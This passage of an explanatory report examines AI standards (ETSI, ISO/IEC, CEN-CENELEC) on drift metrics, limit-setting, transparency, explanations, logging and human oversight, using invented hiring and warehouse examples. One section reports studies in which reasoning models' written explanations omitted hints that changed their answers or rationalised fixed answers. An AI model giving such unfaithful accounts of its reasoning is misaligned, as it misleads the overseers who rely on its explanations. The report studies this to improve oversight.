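ETSI's other example is a model that forecasts a web shop's sales for the coming week. Data drift, such as a change in customers' habits, could lead the shop to order too much stock or too little. The provider measures drift daily with the Population Stability Index (PSI) and sets a limit of 0.20. In the sample report, the index reaches 0.27 after three days above the limit. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has about a week to retrain the model on recent data and update its input scaling.

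To calculate the index, the provider sorts the data into groups and compares each group's share in training (*p*) with its share in use (*q*):

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. If the shop's orders fall into three price groups, the calculation could look like this:

| Price group | Share in training | Share in use | Contribution |
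|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| **Total** | | | **0.24** |

This result fails ETSI's limit of 0.20. Banking analysts, who use the index to monitor credit models, usually treat values below 0.10 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change, so by their rule it would call for only some investigation. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both banking thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, who gave the index its name, and call them arbitrary.

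A fixed limit works poorly because the index depends on sample size. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the index's average when nothing has changed as roughly the number of groups minus one, multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. For two samples of 500 in ten groups, the average is about 0.036. With a huge training set and only 50 new records, it rises to about 0.18. The approximation is crude for such a small sample, but it suggests that chance alone could often trigger ETSI's alarm.

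In large samples the opposite happens. If 100,000 of a million customers moved from the low price group to the high one, the index would be only 0.06, which counts as stable. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that a statistically sound limit falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups. Potgieter and colleagues propose a different statistic. The user first states how far any group's share may move before the change matters, and the limit is calculated from that tolerance, the sample size and the number of groups. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, but a limit of five percentage points is much easier to discuss than an index value of 0.20.

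The choice of groups can also decide the result. If the provider merges the low and middle price groups, the shares go from 80/20 to 60/40 and the index drops from 0.24 to 0.196, so the same orders now pass. ETSI requires metrics to be precise enough to rule out ambiguity, but its example does not specify the groups or how the provider combines the many inputs of a forecasting model into one index.

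The index is also undefined if a group has no members in the new data, as Karasan and Hekimoğlu point out. Potgieter and colleagues' version leaves such a group out of the sum. If the shares went from 50/30/20 to 60/40/0, that version would give 0.05, which would count as stable even though a fifth of the market had disappeared. If 1% of orders had remained in the high group, with 60% and 39% in the others, the index would have been 0.61.

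### Who sets the limit

In both of ETSI's examples, the provider's own team sets the limit. TS 104 008 requires a justification based on the intended use and the context, but the reasoning behind the leak limit relies on the scanner's false alarms, which are unrelated to how much a leak harms the customer. A hospital's support desk and a shoe shop's could use the same scanner, and would then have the same reason for allowing 0.5%.

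Stakeholders review and approve the specification before monitoring begins, and so does an outside assessor unless the provider assesses itself. ETSI's definition of stakeholders includes people affected by the system. But according to its list of who receives which documents, affected people get only public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety, while the provider has the full specification. A customer whose phone number leaks is unlikely to have known about the limit or approved it.

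A standard could take this decision away from the provider. ETSI says harmonised standards may specify details such as performance thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai reject general pass marks, pointing out that a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Much of the risk also arises outside the model. For example, the danger from a system that predicts equipment failures depends on how operators read its warnings and how false alarms affect their trust. On this view, general standards should fix the measurement methods and the form of the evidence, and leave others to set the limits.

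One can object that a standard without limits certifies only a provider's paperwork. A provider could allow leaks in 5% of outputs, justify that limit in writing, measure the rate every week, file the evidence and still conform. A competitor that allowed 0.1% would get the same certificate, and a buyer who saw only the certificates could not tell which assistant leaked less. Providers also have an incentive to choose limits they already meet.

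Bisconti and Galisai propose a second layer of standards for particular sectors or uses. A standard for clinical triage, for instance, would take its tests from the general standard and set the minimum share of sick patients the system must identify and of healthy patients it must clear. A rail standard could use the same tests with quite different limits. Where nobody knows the right limit yet, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages and monitoring it for early signs of harm.

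This is a good answer for medicine and rail, which have long experience of setting safety limits, but a much weaker one for hiring, which has few agreed figures. Until somebody writes a standard for recruitment tools, the provider of the ranking tool will choose its own number, and the objection about paperwork holds. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that with two layers, the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is checking.

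A general standard could still restrict the provider's freedom without setting a number. It could require the provider to publish the limit next to the result, and to claim a pass only when the whole confidence interval meets that limit. Three leaks in 1,000 outputs would then not count as a pass against a 0.5% limit in any sector.

### Repeating a measurement

An outside laboratory can check a result only by reproducing it, which is difficult with AI because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Fixing the random starting values and the software versions suppresses this variation, but the system will not run under those conditions in practice. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose defining reproducibility as stable measured properties rather than identical outputs. The laboratory would take a baseline under fixed conditions, vary the conditions in a controlled way,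 and report how much the results change between runs and between machines.

For the ranking tool, a laboratory might find wrong dates in 1.6% of CVs in one run and 1.8% in the next. Both figures are under the 2% limit, so the property is stable even though the errors differ.

For an applicant, though, the individual output matters. The tool could misread the same share of CVs in every run but misread different people's each time, so whether she gets an interview would depend on which run the employer used. An average would not reveal this. To detect it, the provider can also measure another property, such as the share of applicants who move into or out of the interview list when it runs the tool again.

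### When a system meets the metric but lacks the property

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a measure captures the property it stands for. A metric can fail to capture that property even when the sample is large and the scanner is flawless.

ETSI's leak rate is meant to represent privacy. The scanner looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers. A summary that mentions "the only night porter at the Leeds office, who is on dialysis" contains none of these, but his colleagues would know at once who he is. The metric also counts outputs rather than people, so a summary that exposes 500 customers counts the same as one that exposes a single customer. ETSI's example lists accountability as a second dimension. The records that link each result to a requirement may help somebody hold the provider to account, but the example's only metric is the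 leak rate, which doesn't measure whether anyone can do so.

Providers can also improve the number without improving the system. An assistant with 6 leaks in 1,000 entries fails at 0.6%. Because the metric covers log entries as well as outputs, the provider can add 1,000 log lines that contain no personal data, and the rate falls to 0.3%. The assistant then passes with the same 6 leaks. An engineer might do this without intending to cheat, by turning on more detailed logging.

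The drift index has a similar weakness. ETSI use it as a sign of robustness and accuracy, but it only compares the inputs with the training data. A shift in sales towards expensive products every December may raise the index without making the forecasts worse. The index would also miss concept drift in the ranking tool, where what the employer wants changes while the applicants stay the same. Retraining on recent data, the remedy in ETSI's example, would lower the index almost automatically, even if the new model forecast no better than the old one, because the recent data become the new basis for comparison.

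Traceability lets an auditor follow the index back to Article 15 and confirm that somebody chose that index, but it does not show whether the choice was right. TS 104 008 requires each metric to be "directly and demonstrably related" to its requirement and quality dimension, but it does not prescribe how to demonstrate the relation. It does provide for using results to re-examine earlier choices.

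The forecasting model is quite easy to check because actual sales figures arrive every week. The provider can compare past values of the index with the forecast errors from the same weeks. If the errors grew in weeks when the index was low, or stayed small when it was high, the provider should measure the errors directly and use the index only as an early warning, if at all. The ranking tool is harder to check because the employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

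## Transparency: documentation, explanations and logs

An outsider can check a provider's measurements only with information the provider supplies. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system is transparent if the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about it. In practice, this information consists of documentation, which describes the system as a whole, explanations, which give the reasons for single outputs, and logs, which record what the system did and when. An employer with an excellent manual for the ranking tool may still be unable to tell a rejected applicant why she ranked 412th out of 900.

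| Kind of information | Contents for the ranking tool | Main recipients | Life-cycle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Purpose, training data, accuracy, limits, instructions | Employer, auditors, authorities; a summary for applicants | Begun at inception, delivered at deployment, revised at every update |
| Explanation | The main reasons for one applicant's rank | Developers, recruiters, the applicant | Design and testing, then operation |
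| Log | Time, software version, input, score, what the recruiter did | Provider, employer, authorities on request | Operation, and for some time afterwards |

ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), technical report TR 104 119, uses a recruitment tool as one of its examples. Applicants get the least information. The auditor receives details of the training data, the bias detection methods and the results for different demographic groups. The employer receives a summary of fairness figures and step-by-step instructions. For people affected by a system, ETSI mostly suggests a plain account of how the system handles their data, including how long it keeps the data. An applicant could read that without learning anything about her rank. Article 86 of the AI Act lets her ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

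### Describing the system

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered 12792, is a structured list of things that somebody could disclose about a system. It has four levels:

- **Context** covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices.
- **System** covers intended purposes, precluded uses, limitations and performance.
- **Model** covers the algorithm, how the developers built the model and the data they used.
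- **Dataset** covers where the data came from, how people prepared them and what biases they have.

Datasets have their own level because several systems can reuse the same one, according to the draft of ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024). The provider of the ranking tool would describe its archive of old applications at the dataset level and list "do not use for promotions" among the precluded uses at the system level. The standard is meant to help people identify what they need to know and to give them common terms for it, so a provider could adopt every term and still disclose very little.

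A European draft standard, prEN 18229-2, sets out requirements for the AI Act. It is the second part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* and is meant for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. The Act itself already lists much of the information that deployers must receive. According to ETSI's summary of Article 13, the instructions for use state the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, level of accuracy, necessary hardware and maintenance, and how to interpret its output.

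ETSI's *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224, 2025) requires a statement of the system's purpose that laypeople can understand. Its example is a garden camera that recognises animals at night. The owner can read what the camera is for, then walk a dog past it and see whether it reports a dog. An employer could test the ranking tool in a similar way by submitting two CVs that differ only in a five-year career gap.

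The designer also has to publish the system's expected accuracy, preferably as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's positive choices that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct candidates that it finds. ETSI gives the example of a face-recognition door that should admit 120 people but admits 100, 98 of them correctly. Its precision is 98% and its recall is 82%. If the employer interviews the tool's top 20 applicants and finds 15 of them suitable, precision is 75%. Recall also depends on how many of the other 880 were suitable, which is unknown because nobody interviewed them. The provider can estimate recall on old applications that experts have assessed in full, but it should say that the figure comes from a test and not from real use.

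Providers often start from existing templates, such as model cards (short sheets on a model's uses and performance) and datasheets for datasets. ETSI compared these schemes with the AI Act and found that they generally cover data well, but only five adequately covered data validation and impact assessment. Most had little or nothing on human oversight, monitoring and other controls. A provider that fills in a popular template could therefore describe its archive of data thoroughly but leave out how a recruiter overrides a system's ranking. ETSI's testing group plans further guidelines and templates to support regulatory compliance.

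### Scoring disclosure

Most of these documents list items without specifying how much transparency is enough. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is an attempt to grade transparency on a scale. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, in which a system gets a separate level from 0 to 5 for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

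For users, level 1 requires a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask why the system just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can ask what the system would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

Separate levels for each group improve on a single grade because they would reveal a ranking tool that serves recruiters well but gives everyone else no information. Testers can verify most of the levels by checking that a function exists, such as a "why" button, but this shows little about the quality of its answers. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, and testing whether information is honest is much harder than checking for a function.

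The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 13 developers averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, though the averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of models after release. IBM's score shows that commercial developers can disclose far more than most do. Poor disclosure also limits what smaller providers can document. If the ranking tool runs on a model whose developer reveals nothing about its training data, the tool's provider cannot fill in that part of the taxonomy.

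A higher score can reflect useful disclosure even though few recruiters and hardly any applicants will read a dataset inventory. One auditor, journalist or trade union that finds the training data come from a single warehouse firm can tell thousands of applicants. ETSI note that organisations with more expertise and power can represent affected people. Low readership is a much bigger problem for documents that readers must use themselves, such as instructions for recruiters. ETSI suggest usability testing for these. A provider could give ten recruiters the manual and count how many can then explain what a score of 0.41 means.

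### What providers may keep back

ETSI and ISO/IEC define transparency differently. ETSI's specification defines it as being open to inspection "with no hidden properties", though a note exempts mechanisms that protect intellectual property. The ISO/IEC definition covers only "appropriate" information, and a note in an ISO/IEC draft on explainability states that some disclosures can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. The published version of ISO/IEC 12792 has a clause on constraints on disclosure that is not listed in the 2024 draft's table of contents.

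Providers have reasonable grounds for some secrecy, because a competitor could use detailed documentation to copy a model and an attacker could use it to look for weaknesses. ETSI's answer is to vary disclosure by audience, so that a high-risk system is fully open at least to its assessors. This would work well if every system had an outside assessor, but providers of hiring systems assess themselves before sale, so it is possible that nobody outside the company would see the full documentation unless an authority asked for it.

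ETSI also borrow Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They apply it to AI as an aim, and admit that methods for protecting an open model from theft are still under study. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a cipher's user can change a leaked key, whereas a ranking model has no equivalent part that the provider can replace while the rest stays public.

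Applicants might also game a published rule, but how much this matters depends on the rule. If the tool gives points for a welding certificate, applicants can raise their scores by learning to weld, which makes them better candidates. If it gives points for certain phrases because past recruits happened to use them, disclosure would quickly make the tool useless, but an employer should not be selecting people by those phrases anyway. Fear of gaming is therefore a poor reason to hide the criteria for a job, though it is a fairly good reason to hide the details of a fraud detector.

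### Explaining one rank

ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Developers use explanations to find bugs, users to decide how far to rely on a system, and providers to demonstrate compliance. A global explanation describes how a model generally works, while a local one explains a single output, such as one applicant's rank.

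ISO/IEC sort explanation methods into four main families. Empirical analysis includes ablation, in which developers remove part of a system or its input and see what changes. Post hoc methods analyse a finished model, for instance by estimating how much each input contributed to a score. Inherently interpretable models are simple enough to read directly, such as a short table of points for qualifications and experience. In the last family, developers design the system to produce informative output as it runs, such as a written rationale beside each answer.

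In the March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale from a justification. A rationale is information on which the system based its decision, while a justification is information that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the tool ranks a woman low because of her career gap, but the accompanying explanation is that she has no forklift licence. Her lack of a licence may justify the low rank, but the tool didn't base the rank on it. Both count as explanations under the draft, but only the rationale would help her find out whether the tool discriminated.

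The draft also defines behavioural accuracy as how well the outcomes predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This can be measured, but a high score doesn't show that the explanation identifies the cause of those decisions. The rule "former part-time workers rank low" might correctly predict 95 ranks in 100 even if the model reacts only to career gaps, because people who have worked part-time also tend to have career gaps.

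Researchers therefore test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. They replaced the model's learned values with random ones. Some heat-map methods still produced almost the same map, so their maps could not have shown what the model had learned.

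Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes it easier to overlook what the explanations leave out. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers can't treat a detailed explanation as a sign that nothing was left out.

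A test without planted hints gave much lower rates of failure. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question. A model that answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" has rationalised an answer it would have given regardless. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

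The same model did badly on one test of faithfulness and almost perfectly on another. Consistent answers to reversed questions don't show that a model's explanations will mention an influence when there is a reason to omit it. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may no longer hold, but a provider can easily repeat the tests on its own system. For the ranking tool, it could insert a career gap into 500 CVs, find the ones whose rank drops, and count how many of their new explanations mention the gap. A standard could set a threshold for this count, which it can't do for a requirement to "provide meaningful explanations".

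### Whether explanations improve decisions

An accurate explanation of a model may not help people use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

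*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied people who were about as accurate as the AI that advised them. Explanations made these people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. An annex to the ISO/IEC draft lists both information overload and excessive persuasion as dangers.

Other experiments have had better results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check, for example by marking the route. This suggests that explanations meant to support human oversight should be easy to check. A recruiter cannot check "Work experience lowered this score by 0.3", but can spot a misreading in seconds if the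 explanation is "The tool found no employment between 2019 and 2024", with a link to that part of the CV.

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), adds that staff may have to pass an explanation on to the person affected. A recruiter who doesn't understand why a system ranked an applicant as it did can't explain the ranking to that applicant.

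### A log entry for one applicant

Explanations are least useful when someone disputes a decision months later, because the provider may have changed the model by then. Logs are meant to preserve a record of what happened. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, describes common capabilities and an information model for recording events. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It refers to 24970 and adds requirements for the AI Act, including how the provider uses risk management to choose which events to log. prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on 30 May 2027.

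CEN-CENELEC define an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Counting missing changes as events is useful in hiring, where the most important event may be that no recruiter opened an application.

Their definition of traceability for Article 12 is less helpful to applicants. It means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct how the system functioned and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could prove that the ranking tool ran exactly as sold without recording why one woman was ranked 412th.

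ETSI's report on documentation gives a sample log entry with a time, an input number, a decision and a score of 0.87. A rejected applicant could learn only her score from such an entry. ETSI's specification recommends a fuller record with the time and its basis, the software versions, the hardware and data involved, and who is responsible for resolving the consequences. The invented entry below includes most of these items and adds what an investigator would need to examine a single case.

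| Field | Entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Event and trigger | Recruiter R-07 started ranking for vacancy 1187 | Who used the tool, and for which job |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | The order of events |
| Applicant code | A-5531 | Whose case it is, without her name |
| Original input | Link to the stored CV, with a digital fingerprint | What she sent, and whether anyone has altered it |
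| Input as the model received it | Employed 2012–2019 and 2024–2026 | Whether the software read the CV correctly |
| Versions and settings | CV reader 1.8, model 3.2, job profile 4 | Which system to rerun |
| Output | Score 0.41, rank 412 of 900 | The result under dispute |
| Explanation shown | "Limited recent experience" | What the recruiter knew |
| Human action | Application not opened; R-07 rejected ranks 21–900 at 15:40 | Whether a person reviewed the case |
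| Responsible party | Provider for the CV reader, employer for the rejection | Who has to put it right |

An investigator would first compare the CV with the model's input. Suppose the CV lists a part-time job from 2019 to 2024 in a side column, and the software missed it. The investigator corrects the dates and reruns version 3.2, which now gives a score of 0.78. She also needs the scores of the other 899 applicants to work out the applicant's new rank. With the corrected score, the applicant would have come 17th and reached the interview list.

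She can then test the model itself by putting the gap back and changing nothing else. The score falls to 0.41 again, so the gap caused the low rank. This test is stronger evidence than any explanation the tool generated at the time, but she can run it only if the provider has kept version 3.2. If the model's output varies from run to run, she would have to repeat each test several times.

Such a log is also a large collection of personal data, because for every vacancy it holds the career histories of 900 people, most of whom will never complain. CEN-CENELEC's draft has provisions on log protection and privacy, and defines de-identification as removing the link between a person and the identifying details. If that link were removed completely, nobody could find the record of an applicant who did complain. It is better to replace names with codes, keep the list that connects them separately,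 and open it only when someone disputes a decision.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the log. The AI Act sets a general minimum of six months. If any identified hazardous situation involves irreversible harm, CEN-CENELEC's draft requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. A lost job opportunity is arguably irreversible once somebody else has the job, and a pattern of discrimination may become visible only after a dozen vacancies. The provider could keep full entries while applicants can still bring a claim, then delete the CVs and keep only the scores, versions and outcomes. The remaining data would still show a pattern across vacancies but would not be enough to reconstruct one applicant's case.

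## Controllability and human oversight

Logs help people investigate a bad decision afterwards, but to prevent the harm, somebody has to notice a fault while the system is running, and the system has to respond when they intervene. Controllability is the degree to which a human or other authorised agent can observe a system, intervene in it and move it to another state. Human oversight is the work of the people who use the system's controls, and they may do it badly even when the controls are excellent.

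### States and control points

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification, describes control much as an engineer would for a machine. The system is always in one of several states, such as running or paused. A controller observes the state and gives an instruction that moves the system to another state. ISO/IEC call this change a transition. The system is controllable if it can show its state to the controller and can accept and carry out the instruction.

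| Term in TS 8200 | Meaning | Example for the job-application ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| State | A stage of operation with observable characteristics | Ranking, paused, waiting for a recruiter's approval |
| Control point | A part of the interface where a controller can apply a control | The pause button; the menu of model versions |
| Span of control | The control points that serve a particular purpose | To undo a bad update, both of the above |
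| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | An administrator locks the settings so that only she can change them |
| Disengagement | A controller releases them | She unlocks the settings |
| Transfer of control | The controller changes | She hands the paused vacancy to a recruiter |
| Cost of control | The resources a control uses, and its outside effects | A two-day pause keeps 900 applicants waiting |
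| Cost of transfer | The same for the handover itself | The recruiter spends an hour learning what went wrong |

A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system is out of control when it can no longer receive or carry out instructions, for example because the connection has failed. Every state that isn't safe is unsafe, including an uncertain one. If an update fails halfway and nobody knows which model is ranking the applicants, the tool is in an unsafe state even if every rank happens to be right. This rule is sensible because it stops a provider from assuming that a system is safe just because no problems have been reported.

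Taken literally, though, the definition would leave the ranking tool with hardly any safe state except "off", because the tool misjudges some applicants whenever it runs. ISO/IEC seem to read "unwanted consequences" more narrowly. In their example, a system wrongly predicts that someone will not repay a loan and blocks the application. They call this a failure to operate as specified, but not a sign that the system has entered an unsafe state. The person who lost the loan would probably disagree, so a provider should define safe states by their effects on applicants as well as by what the software is doing.

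The controller can be a human or another external agent. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. A monitoring program that pauses a ranking tool therefore counts as an external agent, even if the same company sells both in one package. ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but it does not guarantee oversight, because a provider could build a controllable system that no person ever watches.

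### Eight seconds to prevent harm

A recruiter can usually take an hour to respond to a hiring tool, but many machines need a faster response from their operators. Suppose an automated warehouse truck loses its front sensor 8 seconds before it will reach a busy walkway, and a remote operator is supposed to take over. The times in this example are invented.

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
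| Software detects the fault | 1 s | 1 s |
| Alert reaches the operator | 1 s | 2 s |
| Operator understands the alert and takes over | 4 s | 6 s |
| Truck brakes with its load and stands still | 3 s | 9 s |

In this calculation, oversight fails because the truck stops one second too late, even though the operator did nothing wrong. Even instant detection of the fault would not be enough, because the other steps take 8 seconds and the truck would stop just as it reached the walkway. The software would have to detect an earlier warning sign, such as a weakening signal. If that sign appeared 3 seconds before the sensor failed, the truck would stop 2 seconds before it could hurt anyone.

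The alternative is for the software to put the truck into a safe state automatically. If it brakes as soon as it detects the fault, the truck stops after 4 seconds, and the operator only has to decide when to restart it. Machinery engineers already specify such functions. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, notes by Germany's accident insurers on a machine-safety standard, lists what the specification must include: the triggering event, the required reaction, the safe state and the required performance level, which is a grade of reliability. For the truck, the trigger could be half a second without a sensor signal, the reaction would be braking, and the safe state would be a stationary truck with its load lowered.

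Stopping is not always safe. An insulin pump that halts leaves its patient without insulin, and a truck that halts may block a fire exit. False alarms also waste time. If a warehouse truck stops needlessly 20 times a shift and each restart takes 3 minutes, the warehouse loses an hour of the truck's work, and somebody will soon look for a way to switch off the stop function.

TS 8200 has separate clauses on functional and non-functional testing. Functional tests check whether a control does what it should, while non-functional tests check how well it does it, including how fast and under what load. Testers of the truck could use these:

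| Functional tests | Non-functional tests |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the sensor and check that the truck stops | Time every step over several hundred runs with the heaviest load |
| Cut the radio link during a takeover and check that the truck enters its safe state | Repeat the runs at the end of a night shift |
| Have two operators take over at once and check that only one succeeds | Trigger faults in five trucks when one operator is on duty |
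| End a takeover and check that the truck waits for the operator to release it | Count false alarms per shift |

Slow takeovers are the dangerous ones, and testers can learn little about them from an average takeover time of 4 seconds. Even if an operator is fast enough in all 60 trials, the true share of late takeovers could be nearly 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, testers would need about 300 trials without a late takeover.

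Takeover time also depends on how many trucks each operator watches. If one operator watches ten trucks, each truck raises three alerts an hour and each alert occupies her for a minute, she is busy for half of every hour. About half of all alerts will then arrive while she is dealing with another, so the 4-second takeover time will not apply to them.

### What the law and the drafts require

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no such time budget. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.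 For hiring systems, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article does not specify how fast overseers must react or what share of errors they must catch.

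For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of false matches, both will miss only 9%. But if they make the same mistakes because both trust the machine, both could miss close to 30%.

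CEN-CENELEC's draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, goes into much more detail. It has clauses on reaction timeframe, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters have evidently considered problems like the truck's. It also covers the independence of reviewers in biometric identification. According to the German edition, the German public could comment until 7 October 2026.

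The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review could suit the ranking tool if recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications before anyone sends a rejection, but it would be useless for the truck. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. A recruiter might ignore a rank, replace it with her own, or withdraw a rejection already sent.

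The draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 to control and monitoring by people. Because it is guidance, it could not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

In December 2025, ETSI turned its baseline security specification, TS 104 223, into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Under Principle 4 of the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), developers and system operators "should" build in capabilities for human oversight. But where oversight is a risk control, they "shall" design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through that oversight.

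The difference between the two verbs matters for the risk register, where the provider of the ranking tool credited recruiters' rereading with cutting the likelihood of harm from misread CVs from 80% to 30%. Under ETSI's approach, this claim would turn a recommendation into a requirement to verify. However, the requirement covers technical measures, so a provider could show that every difficult CV appears in a recruiter's queue without finding out whether the recruiter spots the mistake.

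| Document | Who controls or oversees | Main contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | A human or another agent | States, transfer of control, testing | Technical specification, April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | People | Guidance on human control and monitoring | Draft |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People | What overseers must be able to do | Law, applying to hiring from December 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Designated people | Reaction time, overload, tests for automation bias | Draft |
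| EN 304 223, Principle 4 | People | Verification where oversight reduces a risk | European Standard, December 2025 |

### Whether overseers catch errors

Researchers can test oversight by planting errors and seeing whether people correct them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They labelled the score as either a person's or an AI's, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. Because the work is the same, any difference in how experts correct the scores under the two labels must come from the label. Monash University's account of the experiment, *AI blind spot* (2026), includes the complaint that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

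In an experiment closer to the ranking tool, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI (European Commission, 2025). They were just as likely to follow a system that was not programmed for fairness as one that was, so they did not filter out the bad advice. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

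Discrimination is very hard to see in a single case. A recruiter who reads one woman's application and its score of 0.41 cannot tell that the tool consistently marks down applicants with career gaps. She would need figures for all 900 applicants, so asking her to approve ranks one at a time is a poor way to look for bias.

Older studies also found problems with human oversight when the errors were visible. Walter (2023), a policy brief, describes an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Explanations may not solve this. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that people in an experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when told how the algorithm worked.

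The best-known figure comes from flight simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports an error rate of around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error. These are old studies of cockpit equipment, so the figure may not apply exactly to recruiters, but they undermine the idea that professional skill is enough to catch such errors.

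Long stretches of correct output probably weaken human oversight. The World Economic Forum suggests that by about the hundredth scan, a radiologist will have drifted from judging the image to confirming the machine's answer. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. If the ranking tool misreads 2% of CVs, a recruiter checks 49 correct readings for every wrong one. People who only check a machine's work may also lose the skill they need to check it.

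Human oversight does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine article mentions operators who intervened when an autonomous car was heading for danger, and child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. In both cases, the overseer could plausibly draw on information besides the system's output. A driver can see the road and a welfare worker may know the family, whereas a recruiter often has only the CV and the score.

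### Making overseers better

One reply to these experiments is that the people in them had badly designed jobs, and that training, lower workloads and better interfaces would help. The evidence is strongest for interfaces that make answers easier to check, as in the maze experiments described under transparency.

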